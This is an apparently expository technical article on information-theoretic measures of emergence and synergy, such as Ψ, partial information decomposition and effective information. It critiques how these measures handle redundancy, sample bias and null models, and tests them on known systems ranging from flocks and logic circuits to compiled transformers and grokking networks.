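Scythia Marrow, Eric Michaud and Hoel applied effective information to trained networks in 2020. They fed maximum-entropy noise into a layer of a feedforward network (where signals travel only from input to output) and measured the mutual information with the next layer. They divided the score into sensitivity, which reflects how well connections transmit changes, and degeneracy, which reflects how much overlapping connections interfere with one another. Both changed during training, and the changes differed between layers. The researchers hoped this would help explain why some networks do well on new inputs.

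The study tracked the strength of the connections between layers. It did not compare groupings of the network's states, which would be needed to show that a trained network has a simpler description with stronger causes. Noise is also a questionable choice of input. It gives equal weight to patterns of activity that no real input would produce, and the network's response to those patterns may have little to do with how it performs its task. The XOR network in the first section has two hidden units and four possible joint states, but its "both" unit is never on without its "either" unit, so a quarter of the weight would fall on a state that never occurs.

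Comparing groupings gets harder as a system grows. Jansma and Hoel could score all 4,140 groupings of a system with eight states, the number that three on-off neurons have. For larger systems, they used a search that samples promising groupings, but they stopped at 40 states, far fewer than the 1,024 that ten on-off neurons have.

Learning a simpler description from data is more feasible. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, trained a neural network to do this. One part compresses the detailed state into a few numbers, another predicts their next values, and a third reconstructs the detailed state from the prediction. Training maximises the effective information of the compressed description while keeping the error in the reconstructed prediction below a limit.

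The limit is necessary because maximising effective information alone can produce a trivial description, one that is easy to predict but contains almost no information about the system. Yang and colleagues also intend the limit to address the problems Eberhardt and Lee identified. It should help, because a description that must predict the detailed state can't freely merge states with very different effects. However, a limit on average error doesn't rule out every ambiguous intervention.

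In one test, they simulated an epidemic and hid its two main variables, the shares of healthy and infected people, in four noisy measurements. The method predicted ten steps ahead better than the alternatives they tried, and its advantage grew when the training data left out part of the range of conditions. They also applied it to flocks, the Game of Life and brain scans of 830 people watching the same film. In all these cases they used the neural network to study another system, but the same method could in principle be applied to recordings of a trained network's activity.

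### Which measure answers which question

The two-bit parity example shows how much the choice of measure matters. In this example, the parity persists 90% of the time, but the individual bits are unpredictable. The detailed description has four states, and the simpler one has two, even and odd.

| Question | Measure | Answer for the parity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole predict something that no unit predicts alone? | Ψ | Yes, 0.53 bits |
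| Can someone predict the variable from its own past, without the units? | Dynamical independence | Yes, the units add 0 bits |
| Does each causal state of the system correspond to one causal state of the variable? | Computational closure | Yes |
| Does grouping increase the information that interventions reveal about the next state? | Effective information | No, it is 0.53 bits either way |
| Does grouping bring the description closer to its maximum? | Causal emergence 2.0 | Yes, the score rises from 0.27 to 0.53 |

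The parity is therefore causally emergent under the definition of Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, not emergent under Hoel's original theory, and emergent under the revised version. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different properties.

Synergy is relevant to a researcher who worries that studying neurons one at a time will miss something. Dynamical independence is more useful to someone who hopes to track a higher-level variable and ignore the neurons altogether, and computational closure adds a way to compare that variable's computation with the system's. Effective information helps in choosing the level at which to intervene, provided it makes sense to weight every state of the system equally.

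## Correct for redundancy, sample size and network size

Suppose a network has ten units that always hold the same number. The number follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 between one time step and the next. If the whole-network variable V is the units' average, V equals that number. For bell-curve variables, a correlation of r corresponds to −½ ln(1 − r²) nats of mutual information, which is 0.83 nats here. V and each unit therefore have 0.83 nats of information about V's next value. Ψ subtracts this information once per unit, which gives 0.83 − 10 × 0.83, or about −7.5 nats. But all ten units carry the same information, so it should be subtracted only once. Adding it back nine times gives 0, the right answer for ten copies of one unit.

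Ψ misses synergy mainly because of double counting, which can be a problem even when the units aren't identical. In the table below, each of ten units depends on its own past with a correlation of 0.9, and no unit influences another. The random noise added to the units can be correlated, which makes them resemble each other. V is again the average, and all figures are in nats.

| Correlation between units | V about its next value | Each unit about V's next value | Ψ | Ψ with nine shares added back |
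|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.29 | −2.12 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −7.47 | 0 |

With ten units, a correlation of only 0.1 lowers Ψ to about zero, and with a thousand units it lowers Ψ to about −42. A negative Ψ in a large network is therefore nearly meaningless.

Both scores are positive even for the units with zero correlation, which are independent of one another. Each unit alone is a poor predictor of an average of ten independent numbers, so predicting the average well requires all of them. This counts as synergy even though the units don't interact, and the correction nearly doubles it.

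### Adding the redundancy back

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct the double counting in stages. They call the method a lattice expansion, after the diagram that PID uses to arrange its terms, in which information shared by more units sits lower down. For n units, it works like this:

1. Compute Ψ as usual. This subtracts any information that m units share m times instead of once.
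2. Find R, the information about V's next value that all n units share. Ψ subtracts it n − 1 times too often, so the first correction is Ψ + (n − 1) × R.
3. For each of the n groups that leave out one unit, add back the group's shared information n − 2 times. Each group's share includes R, so this step adds R a further n(n − 2) times. To compensate, change the multiplier of R from n − 1 to n − 1 − n(n − 2).
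4. Continue with smaller groups, down to pairs. After n − 1 corrections, no double counting remains.

For n units, the first correction needs one redundancy term, the second needs n more and the third another n(n − 1)/2. With ten units, the full set of corrections needs 1,013 terms, so the researcher chooses how many corrections to apply.

Every correction term also needs a rule for measuring redundancy, which Ψ itself doesn't, so a positive corrected score depends on the rule. Sas and colleagues use MMI, with which the first correction takes almost no extra computation because R is the smallest of the values already computed for individual units. But MMI also gives redundancy its largest possible value, so the correction adds back as much as it could under any rule.

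With MMI, the fully corrected score is V's information about its own future minus the best single unit's information about it, so it can be computed without summing 1,013 terms. Suppose three units carry a, b and c nats about V's next value, with a ≤ b ≤ c. The three pairs share a, a and b, and all three units share a. Counting shared information only once gives a + b + c − (a + a + b) + a = c, which is what the best unit carries alone. The same cancellation happens with any number of units.

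This is a much weaker test than Ψ, because the whole only has to predict better than its best single unit. Pooling independent information from the units can achieve that. Sas and colleagues say the full correction equals the synergy among the units, but strictly it is a lower bound on the MMI synergy, because V may predict less than the units do jointly.

The two scores are most useful together. If no PID term is negative, the information that the units carry separately, counted once, lies between the best unit's information and the sum over all units. The amount by which V's information exceeds what the units carry separately therefore lies between Ψ and the fully corrected score. If both scores are positive, the choice of rule doesn't affect the conclusion, but it might if only the corrected score is positive.

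### Flocks and fish

Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ in 2020 on a well-known model of flocking. Each bird steers towards the middle of the flock, away from its nearest neighbour, and in the same direction as the birds around it. The researchers simulated ten birds, used the flock's centre of mass as V, and averaged 25 runs of 5,000 steps for each strength of avoidance. Without avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre. At intermediate strengths, flocks formed and broke up, and with strong avoidance the birds scattered.

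Ψ was positive only in the intermediate range, where an earlier measure by Anil Seth had also indicated emergence. At one extreme, the birds scattered and the centre of mass predicted its own future poorly. At the other, the birds circled and the centre of mass predicted its future well, but the individual birds' contributions added up to more. Rosas and colleagues suspected that redundancy was masking synergy in the circling flock.

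Sas and colleagues repeated the simulation with 20 runs at each of three settings. They also analysed six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank. Each recording had 10,000 steps at 20 frames per second, and V was the school's centre of mass. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| System | Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid flock, no avoidance | −1.39 (1.65) | 0.66 (0.21) |
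| Intermediate flock | 0.63 (0.08) | 0.78 (0.08) |
| Scattered flock | 0.34 (0.05) | Almost unchanged |
| Fish schools | −0.01 (0.14) | 0.98 (0.19) |

The rigid flock's score changed most, as the redundancy explanation predicts. For the fish, the finding of emergence depends entirely on the correction, and therefore on the rule. The researchers had expected a positive Ψ because the schools looked like the intermediate flock, and they interpret the corrected score as evidence of emergence that Ψ failed to detect. That may be right, but MMI redundancy is never negative, so the first correction can only raise a score. They also conclude that the fish show no downward causation because Δ, the score for it, is negative, but a negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ.

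The positive score for the scattered flock is puzzling, because Ψ failed at high avoidance in the 2020 paper. The difference may come from how strong the avoidance was or how the researchers prepared the data. The 2020 paper describes each bird by its distance from the centre of the environment, and the new paper uses its distance from the centre of mass.

More seriously, either choice violates an assumption of the proof that a positive Ψ implies synergy. The proof requires V to be computable from the units, but a list of distances doesn't determine where the centre of mass is. Two birds that are each 5 metres from the middle of the environment have a centre of mass 5 metres out if they are together, and in the middle if they are on opposite sides. The centre of mass therefore contains information that the distances don't, and some of its predictive advantage may come from that. The fish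 analysis has the same flaw. Repeating it with full positions would show how much this matters.

The most awkward result is that the rigid flock still scores below the intermediate one after the first correction, but above it after all nine. With all nine corrections, the score only falls as avoidance rises. Sas and colleagues call this unexpected and want a finer search of the settings before drawing a firm conclusion. They suggest that emergence in the rigid flock is "driven by redundancy", which is an odd description under a theory that equates emergence with synergy.

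The expectation that the intermediate flock is more emergent than the rigid one rests mostly on how lifelike the intermediate flock looks. Ψ seemed to confirm it, but the rigid flock scored low partly because Ψ counted the same information up to ten times, so the result is much weaker evidence than it first appeared. Nobody knows independently how emergent either flock is, so the expectation should not be used to grade measures.

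The fully corrected score isn't a good replacement, though. Under MMI, it only compares the centre of mass with the best single bird. A steadily circling flock scores well because its centre is very predictable. The score is reasonable for that comparison, but it is a poor way to rank how collective flocks are, since ten units that ignore each other score 0.79.

### Estimating information from limited data

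All these figures are estimates, and estimates of mutual information tend to be too high in small samples. Even unrelated variables show some association by chance, and the simplest estimator, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, counts that association as information. If the two variables have *a* and *b* possible states, *N* independent samples give an excess of about (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)/(2*N*) nats.

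This inflates synergy in particular, because a pair of units has more joint states than either unit alone. Suppose a researcher takes 100 samples of two unrelated, random units, sorts each unit's activity into three bins, and uses their joint next state as the target. Each unit appears to carry 2 × 8/200 = 0.08 nats about the target, and the pair appears to carry 8 × 8/200 = 0.32 nats. The spurious synergy under MMI is then roughly 0.24 nats. With two bins per unit, it drops to about 0.03 nats.

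For this reason, Riedl (2025) used two bins to analyse the number-guessing groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Riedl also added half a count to every possible outcome, so that rare outcomes missing from the sample would not get a probability of zero, and checked the results with a second bias correction.

For Ψ in a large network, the bias is usually in the opposite direction. If V and every unit have three bins and there are 1,000 samples, each mutual information estimate is about 0.002 nats too high. Ψ adds one such estimate for V and subtracts one for each unit, so with 10,000 units it comes out about 20 nats too low. Adding neurons to an analysis without adding samples can therefore be enough to make Ψ negative.

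Researchers often avoid bins by assuming that all the variables jointly follow a bell curve, so that correlations determine the information. This needs far less data but detects only linear relationships. The product of two independent ±1 values has zero correlation with any weighted sum of them, so this method detects no information in XOR. A rank transform replaces each value with its rank and spreads the ranks along a bell curve. This reduces the effect of outliers and uneven scales, but it treats each variable separately, so the method still misses XOR. Estimators that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution can detect such relationships, but they need more data.

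Successive states of a network also resemble each other, so a long recording contains fewer independent samples than time steps. For two unrelated series that each have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, 1,000 steps are equivalent to only about 105 independent samples when testing whether the series are correlated. The 2020 flock analysis used an estimator that compares each state with similar states elsewhere in the recording, and excluded those within ten steps to avoid counting the same moment twice. With an artificial network, rerunning it from new starting states is often easier.

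### Comparing with a null model

A null model checks for chance positive scores more directly than a bias formula, which can't cover every way they arise. The researcher removes the structure of interest from the data, recomputes the score many times, and sees whether the original stands out. The most important choice is what to keep. Shifting each unit's recording by a different amount of time keeps its own dynamics but breaks its alignment with the others. If V is recomputed from the shifted units, the ten independent units still score about 0.41, which correctly shows that their Ψ can be positive without interaction.

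One of Riedl's null models shuffled the agents' identities to test for stable roles. Another shifted their guesses in time, and a third shuffled blocks of two rounds, which kept some of the short-term dependence. Riedl also simulated a baseline with no synergy between agents. In the block-shuffled test of Ψ, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined p-value across all groups was below 10⁻¹⁶.

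A weak effect in most groups could explain both figures. A small mismatch between the null model and the data could too, because combining 600 groups magnifies any error they share. Riedl's other checks, including removing time trends, make a mismatch less likely. But the result is evidence about the groups on average and doesn't justify calling any particular group emergent.

Comparing two networks raises a further problem, because the balance of synergy and redundancy changes with the total amount of information. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show this with a target equal to half of one source plus half of another, plus noise. The sources have a variance of 20 and a correlation of 0.5. Under MMI, the figures work out as follows:

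| Noise variance | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 nats | 0.61 | 0.78 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.07 nats | 0.05 | 0.02 | 26% |

Changing only the noise has taken the system from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Dividing by the total doesn't remove this effect, as the last column shows. The effect matters for trained networks because training usually increases the information that units carry about the answer. Proca and colleagues reported synergy as a share of the total, so some of the differences between their networks might reflect different totals.

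Liardi and colleagues instead compare each system with random systems that have the same total. Their method, NuMIT, has four steps:

1. Measure the system's total information and decompose it.
2. Generate a random system of the same general type, and adjust its noise until its total matches.
3. Decompose the random system, and repeat many times.
4. Report where the real system's synergy falls among the random ones, as a percentile.

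They tried this on brain recordings from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Raw synergy was lower than with a placebo for all three drugs. Dividing synergy by total information gave few significant differences and no consistent pattern. When synergy was measured relative to matched random systems, it was higher for all three drugs. The raw and matched results are compatible because the brains had less synergy in absolute terms, but more than expected given how little total information they had.

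Matching also made two redundancy rules agree better about the drugs' effects on synergy. For each drug separately, the correlation between the rules rose to between 0.69 and 0.79. In the model that pooled the drugs, which the researchers treat as their main evidence, it rose only from −0.10 to 0.11, which is still weak.

The usefulness of a matched null model depends on its random systems. Liardi and colleagues used linear ones for the brain data and acknowledge that these can't represent nonlinear dynamics. This would be a serious limitation in a trained network, where much of the computation depends on nonlinear functions. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* adapts the method to recorded neurons by simulating pairs of on-off neurons with the same time-delayed information, which is closer to what an analyst of artificial neurons would need.

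### A checklist

Riedl and Rosas also provide 14 reporting guidelines for synergy claims, covering the claim, the modelling choices, the comparison and the software. The table condenses them, puts them in the order a researcher would work through them, and adds a symptom for each failure.

| Step | What to do | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the exact quantity, its sign, and how many units it considers at once | A result about pairs becomes a claim about the whole network |
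| 2 | Justify the units, target and time lag, and try an alternative for each | The verdict changes with a choice that nobody can defend |
| 3 | Name the redundancy rule and repeat with one that can disagree | Units that merely store their own bits appear synergistic |
| 4 | Run the whole pipeline on logic gates with known answers | XOR doesn't give 1 bit of synergy |
| 5 | Compare the number of samples with the number of joint states, and correct for bias | The score keeps drifting as samples are added |
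| 6 | Allow for similarity between successive states | Significance disappears when the samples come from separate runs |
| 7 | Choose a null model and say what it keeps and destroys | The null model scores as high as the real data |
| 8 | Report the total information and every term of Ψ alongside the score | Ψ sinks as similar units are added, while V predicts itself as well as before |
| 9 | Match conditions before comparing networks | The difference vanishes or reverses once the totals match |
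| 10 | Say whether the claim concerns behaviour or mechanism, and whether anyone intervened | A correlation appears in the abstract as a cause |
| 11 | Publish the code, software versions, random seeds and sample counts | Another group can't reproduce the score |

Riedl and Rosas present their items as questions that researchers should be able to answer about a claim, and accept exceptions if the researcher gives a reason. One item needs such an exception: the warning that a positive Ψ reflects V itself, and not synergy, when the units' terms add up to almost nothing. The warning is sensible when V may depend on something outside the measured units, as in the flocks. In the two-bit parity example, the units' terms are also zero, but V is computed from the bits and the score of 0.53 bits is entirely synergistic. Before dismissing a score like this, a researcher should check whether the recorded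 units fully determine V.

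## Test the measure on systems whose workings are known

People can check a thermometer in melting ice because they know the temperature there, but emergence measures have no such reference point. Researchers can read a trained network's weights, record every unit and rerun any input, but none of this data labels a computation as emergent, so they can't look up whether a high score is right. The best available substitute is to test the measure on a system about which some relevant fact is certain for other reasons, and see whether the measure's result agrees with that fact.

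Three kinds of fact can be certain in this way, and they bear on the three claims about emergence that are easy to confuse.

| What is known | How a researcher can know it | Claim it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring: which units influence which | Writing the rule that updates the units | The units interact |
| Algorithm: which steps lead to the output | Building the network from a program, or working out its method afterwards | The network uses the information |
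| Location: what each unit and group reveals about the target | Generating the units' values from the target | No single unit carries the information |

A trained network comes with only the first of these, and even that is less useful than it sounds, because in most networks nearly every unit in one layer connects to nearly every unit in the next, so units almost always interact. Where information is located also depends on the inputs. The small XOR network has only four possible inputs, so we can list them all and calculate exactly what each unit carries, but this is impossible for a language model.

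### A bit that three units hold and no two do

A positive control is a system in which the measure should find something. The cleanest one for joint information borrows a method that cryptographers use to split a secret among several people. The secret is a random bit. Two coin flips set units 1 and 2, and unit 3 is then chosen so that the number of ones among the three units is even if the secret bit is 0 and odd if it is 1.

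| Secret bit | Possible states of the three units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Any two of the three units take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often in both rows. Single units and pairs therefore carry 0 bits about the secret, but all three units together carry 1 bit.

Any test that covers only pairs, such as the emergence capacity test that Riedl and Rosas describe, will give this system a score of zero. Estimators that assume normally distributed data also miss the bit, for the same reason they miss XOR. Testing every group of three units would find it, but that test would miss a bit split among four.

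The control is also easy to weaken by a known amount. If each unit independently flips to the wrong value 5% of the time, the three units together carry 0.43 bits about the secret. At 10% they carry 0.20 bits, and at 20% they carry 0.03. Single units and pairs carry exactly zero bits at every error rate.

Measures based on predicting a system's future need controls that change over time, such as the parity examples from Rosas and colleagues. When parity persists 90% of the time and does nothing else, Ψ should be 0.53 bits and Δ, the score for downward causation, should be 0. When parity sets unit 1 and the other units are coin flips, Ψ should be 0 and Δ should be 1 bit. Their preprint adds a third system that follows both rules, for which Ψ should be 0.53 bits and Δ should be 1 bit. A program that gets all three right can at least distinguish the two kinds of emergence.

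### Units that never interact

A negative control is harder to choose, because people disagree about which systems should count as having no emergence. The obvious candidate is a set of units that have no effect on one another, such as the ten independent units used earlier to show double counting, each with a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value. Let V be their sum. It carries the same information as their average, so Ψ is again 0.83 − 0.42 = 0.41 nats, which is clearly positive even though the units don't interact. Adding more units raises Ψ slightly, to a limit of about 0.43. These figures and the ones below are calculated from the bell-curve formula, not measured in experiments.

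PID gives a similar result when the sources are just two of these units and the target is their joint next state. Each unit provides 0.83 nats of information about the target, and the pair provides 1.66. Under the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule, redundancy and synergy are both 0.83 nats.

The time-lagged version of PID, which also splits up the future, produces a stranger result. With MMI used throughout, its sixteen terms are as follows, in nats:

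| Now ↓ / Next → | Redundant | Unique to unit 1 | Unique to unit 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Unique to unit 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.83 |
| Unique to unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| Synergistic | 0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 | 1.66 |

Most people would expect the two entries of 0.83 in the middle, since each unit remembers its own value. Every other entry should be zero, but MMI adds a pattern of positive and negative terms. The synergy-to-synergy term is 1.66 nats, equal to all the information in the system, so someone who looked only at that term would conclude that two unrelated units were entirely synergistic.

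This could affect published work. Mediano and colleagues describe a study of the human brain that measured synergy with the synergy-to-synergy term. Riedl and Rosas describe a study that applied the time-lagged decomposition, with MMI, to pairs of attention heads.

A defender of the theory can reply that these scores are correct, because predicting the sum of ten units well takes all ten, and together they provide more than their separate contributions add up to. This is true, and it meets the definition.

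The theory cannot assign zero synergy to the earlier example of two neurons that each store a random bit without interacting. If the bits never change, Ψ for their XOR is 1 bit, so any PID rule that meets the theory's conditions must give at least 1 bit of synergy between the two neurons. A rule that gives zero, the value many people intuitively expect, must break one of the conditions used to prove that a positive Ψ implies synergy.

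The same problem affects a check that Riedl and Rosas recommend, which is to confirm that the software recovers the known answers for four small gates. In one of these, UNQ, the target is a copy of two independent bits. They add that MMI and a rival rule, BROJA, give different answers for UNQ. BROJA assigns each source 1 bit of unique information and no synergy, which is the intuitive answer. MMI gives 1 bit of synergy, the least that the 2020 theory allows. So even for a gate that only copies two bits, the known answer depends on which rule the researcher accepts, and that choice is still disputed.

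I think a positive score should be taken to support only the claim that no single unit carries the information. It doesn't show that the units interact, because these ten don't, or that anything uses their sum, because only the researcher added them. If a later neuron in a network did the adding, the network would be computing the sum, but a researcher would have to look for that neuron to find out.

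### Mechanisms and behaviours

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) name this distinction in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*. A high-order mechanism is a rule that couples three or more elements in a way that couplings between pairs can't reproduce. A high-order behaviour is a pattern in the resulting data that belongs to the whole and not to the parts. The paper gives an example of high-order behaviour without a high-order mechanism, though people tend to assume that the behaviour requires the mechanism.

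The example has three magnets (physicists call them spins), each of which can point up or down, and a force between each pair pushes them to point in opposite directions. At least two magnets must match because there are only two directions, so the three pairs can't all be opposed at once. If the forces are very strong, the magnets spend equal time in the six arrangements that aren't all up or all down. Six equally likely arrangements have 2.585 bits of uncertainty, and three independent magnets would have 3 bits, so the magnets depend on one another by 0.415 bits in total. Each pair considered alone accounts for only 0.082 bits, or 0.245 for all three pairs. The other 0.17 bits appear only when all three magnets are considered together, although every force acts between just two.

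*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that different mechanisms can produce overlapping behaviour, so we cannot simply infer one from the other. It adds that the order of a mechanism depends on the variables used to describe it and the states the system can reach. For example, the product of three ±1 values looks like a three-way interaction, but if the first two always match, their product is always 1 and only the third matters.

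Riedl and Rosas suggest a practical way to test for interactions directly, which is to fit models that allow interactions among more and more elements at a time and see when the fit stops improving. A model with only pairwise interactions fits the three magnets perfectly, and it also fits the independent bell-curve units. It fails on the secret bit split among three units, where every pair looks random and the pattern involves all four variables. The test therefore distinguishes systems that a positive synergy score would group together, though it takes a lot of computation when there are many elements.

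### Changing the strength of an interaction

Positive and negative controls cover only the extremes. A more demanding test is to increase the interaction gradually and watch how the score changes. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* with a row of particles that move randomly along a line. Springs connect each particle to its neighbours, and a separate force pulls it back towards its own resting position. The whole-network variable V is the centre of mass.

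The forces between the particles cancel out in the centre of mass, so stiffer springs don't change how well V predicts itself, but they make each particle a better predictor of where the centre of mass will go next. Ψ subtracts the particles' contributions, so it falls as the interaction gets stronger. In a very large system with no springs, V still passes the test for causal decoupling, the kind of emergence in which a collective property predicts its own future but not that of any individual part.

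Their equations for two particles are simple enough to work through. In the table, each particle's next position is (0.9 − c) times its own position plus c times the other's, plus noise, where c is the coupling strength. The information figures are in nats and cover one step. For the last column, the particles start from independent random positions, each drawn with that particle's usual spread.

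| Coupling c | Ψ for the centre of mass | MMI synergy | Synergy's share | Transfer entropy between particles | Synergy's share, independent start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 45% | 0.01 | 51% |
| 0.2 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 39% | 0.04 | 53% |
| 0.45 | −0.31 | 0.26 | 31% | 0.15 | 65% |

Ψ and MMI synergy are both highest for the particles that do not interact, which is the opposite of what a measure of interaction should show. This happens because coupling also makes the particles' positions more alike, which adds redundancy and hides any synergy that the coupling creates.

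Starting the particles independently removes that similarity, and synergy's share then rises with the coupling. Liardi and colleagues found the same reversal using their own intervention, at least for predictions up to about five steps ahead. This is a good reason to intervene on a network when possible, as it usually is with an artificial one. However, the share is still 50% with no coupling, so a researcher could use it to compare two systems but couldn't conclude from a single high value that a system's parts interact.

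Transfer entropy, which measures how much one particle's past adds to the prediction of the other, is the only column that starts at zero and rises. When the coupling is weak, transfer entropy grows with the square of the coupling strength, so halving the coupling cuts the signal to about a quarter, and a limited sample could easily miss it.

Liardi and colleagues conclude that the size of Ψ shouldn't be read as an amount of emergence. They suggest calling V "statistically autonomous", since its own past is all you need to predict it. Dynamical independence tests for this property, and the term seems to describe the centre of mass better than "emergent" does.

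They also tested two versions of integrated information, which compares the information a whole system carries about its future with the information its parts carry. Both rose with the coupling over short times, but this trend reversed over long times and when they replaced one of the particles with the centre of mass. They recommend using short time lags and interventions, and not mixing wholes and parts in the same calculation, but say they don't know how far this advice applies to other systems. Their exact results cover only two particles, and their results for longer rows assume weak springs.

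### The Game of Life

Researchers usually demonstrate Ψ on flocking simulations and the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, every cell on a grid switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on, and small patterns called particles can travel across the grid intact. Rosas and colleagues placed two particles facing each other on a grid of 225 cells, varying their types and positions. They ran the game for 1,000 steps, long enough for the collision to settle. V encoded which types of particle were on the grid, regardless of their positions.

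V's information about its own future was 0.99 and Ψ was 0.58, so the 225 cells' separate contributions added up to 0.41. V's information about any single cell's future was at most 0.009, and the researchers suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells. Mediano and colleagues later presented this result under the heading "Confirming intuitions".

The rules of the Game of Life are known completely, but the belief that its particles are emergent is an intuition. This limits the test, because if a measure agrees with that intuition, we learn only that it fits how people use the word "emergent".

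Ψ can be positive even when the cells don't interact. Suppose each of the 225 cells keeps its state forever. The researcher switches on a bar of three cells, horizontal or vertical with equal probability, at a random place on a grid whose opposite edges join. Each cell has a 3 in 225 chance of being on whichever way the bar lies, so no single cell's state gives any information about the bar's direction. The direction never changes, so the starting direction perfectly predicts the later one, and Ψ is 1 bit. That score comes from how the researcher drew the bar and varied its position between runs.

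The Game of Life experiment also varied the particles' positions, which makes single cells uninformative in the same way. Its particles survive because of the game's rule, which makes it different from the grid of frozen cells, but a positive Ψ doesn't detect that difference. It would be useful to run the same starting patterns under a rule with no interaction and compare the scores. Rosas and colleagues included a broadly similar control for their brain recordings. They shuffled the monkey's wrist positions in time, rebuilt V from the shuffled data, and found that Ψ was significantly lower.

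### Logic circuits and a microprocessor

Small logic circuits have known wiring and a known function, and researchers can compute their probabilities exactly. Varley and Hoel (2022), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, used networks of gates to study how information changes when a circuit is described more coarsely. They built an XOR out of other gates and found that the XOR as a whole was more synergistic than the circuit that implemented it. They also found networks in which the coarse description had exactly the same total information, but more of it was synergistic.

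Knowing exactly how a circuit works doesn't determine how to split its information. Varley and Hoel used Williams and Beer's original redundancy rule because it never gives negative values, handles more than two sources and is quick to compute. These are sensible reasons, but they don't show that the rule is correct.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a much larger known system, a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip. The chip was used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, and engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic. The simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

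The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Of 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two bits, that only some of the games require, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

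Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they could have isolated one function, perhaps by making the chip repeat a single calculation. The same applies to measures of emergence. A score averaged over everything a network does mixes many computations. If researchers choose inputs that exercise one of them, they can compare the result with the known mechanism.

The experiment came three years before Ψ, but the chip's adder can be used to test Ψ. To add long numbers, a processor adds two bits at a time along with a carry from the previous column, and the result bit is the parity of all three. When the three inputs are random, this is the same positive control as the secret bit. A working measure should find 1 bit of information about the result in the three inputs together and none in any pair of them, and anyone can check that answer against the circuit diagram.

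### Transformers built from programs

A microprocessor isn't much like a neural network, so researchers have also built transformers with known algorithms. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the two main tools for this. One is Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a working transformer, so the programmer knows what every part does. But the weights look nothing like those of a trained model, and a method could succeed on them only because of that difference.

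InterpBench, a collection of test models, tries to fix this by training a new transformer to carry out the same steps as the compiled one. The training procedure swaps activity between runs on different inputs to check that components play their assigned roles, and it penalises components with no assigned role for contributing to the output. The resulting weights are closer to those of an ordinary model, and a map still links each step of the program to a component.

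Such models are difficult to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to the collection. After training, 21 of the transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program didn't compile in time, which left eight. Anyone using such a model as a reference should first check that it behaves as its program does.

There seem to be no published results from running Ψ, PID or effective information on Tracr or InterpBench models. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) comes closest. It proposes combining an approximation of effective information with a check on whether the parts of a circuit agree with one another. It includes a toy example and leaves tests on language models for later.

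Filling this gap would take little work, but the existing models might not be a fair test. Their designers built them to check methods that locate circuits, so they assign each step of the program to particular components. In most cases, a single component is therefore likely to hold each variable. That makes the models useful as negative controls for information spread across components, but a measure could do well on them by always giving low scores. The test would also need programs that split a variable across three attention heads, so that some models should score high.

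### Networks that learned to add

The last group of known systems learned their algorithms on their own, and researchers worked out those algorithms afterwards. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network trained on it often memorises its examples first and only much later suddenly starts getting new ones right, a pattern called grokking.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. The network turns each number into waves of a few key frequencies and combines them to get the waves for the sum. To confirm this, the researchers removed all the other frequencies in one test and only the key ones in another. Repeating both tests throughout training showed that the network had learned this method before its accuracy on unseen examples jumped.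 The jump came while the network was clearing out what it had memorised.

The task suits tests of emergence measures because it is a larger version of XOR, which is addition on a clock with two hours. With 97 numbers and random inputs, neither input alone gives any information about the answer, but together they give all 6.6 bits. We therefore know exactly how information about the answer is distributed across the inputs. Training does not change this distribution, so only a change inside the network can be evidence about learning.

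Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) applied an emergence measure to this task in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*. They trained small networks with 250 hidden neurons, sorted the neurons into ten groups, and computed the O-information, the balance between redundancy and synergy, for every combination of groups. In networks that later grokked, synergy peaked early. With strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, synergy rose sharply and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved.

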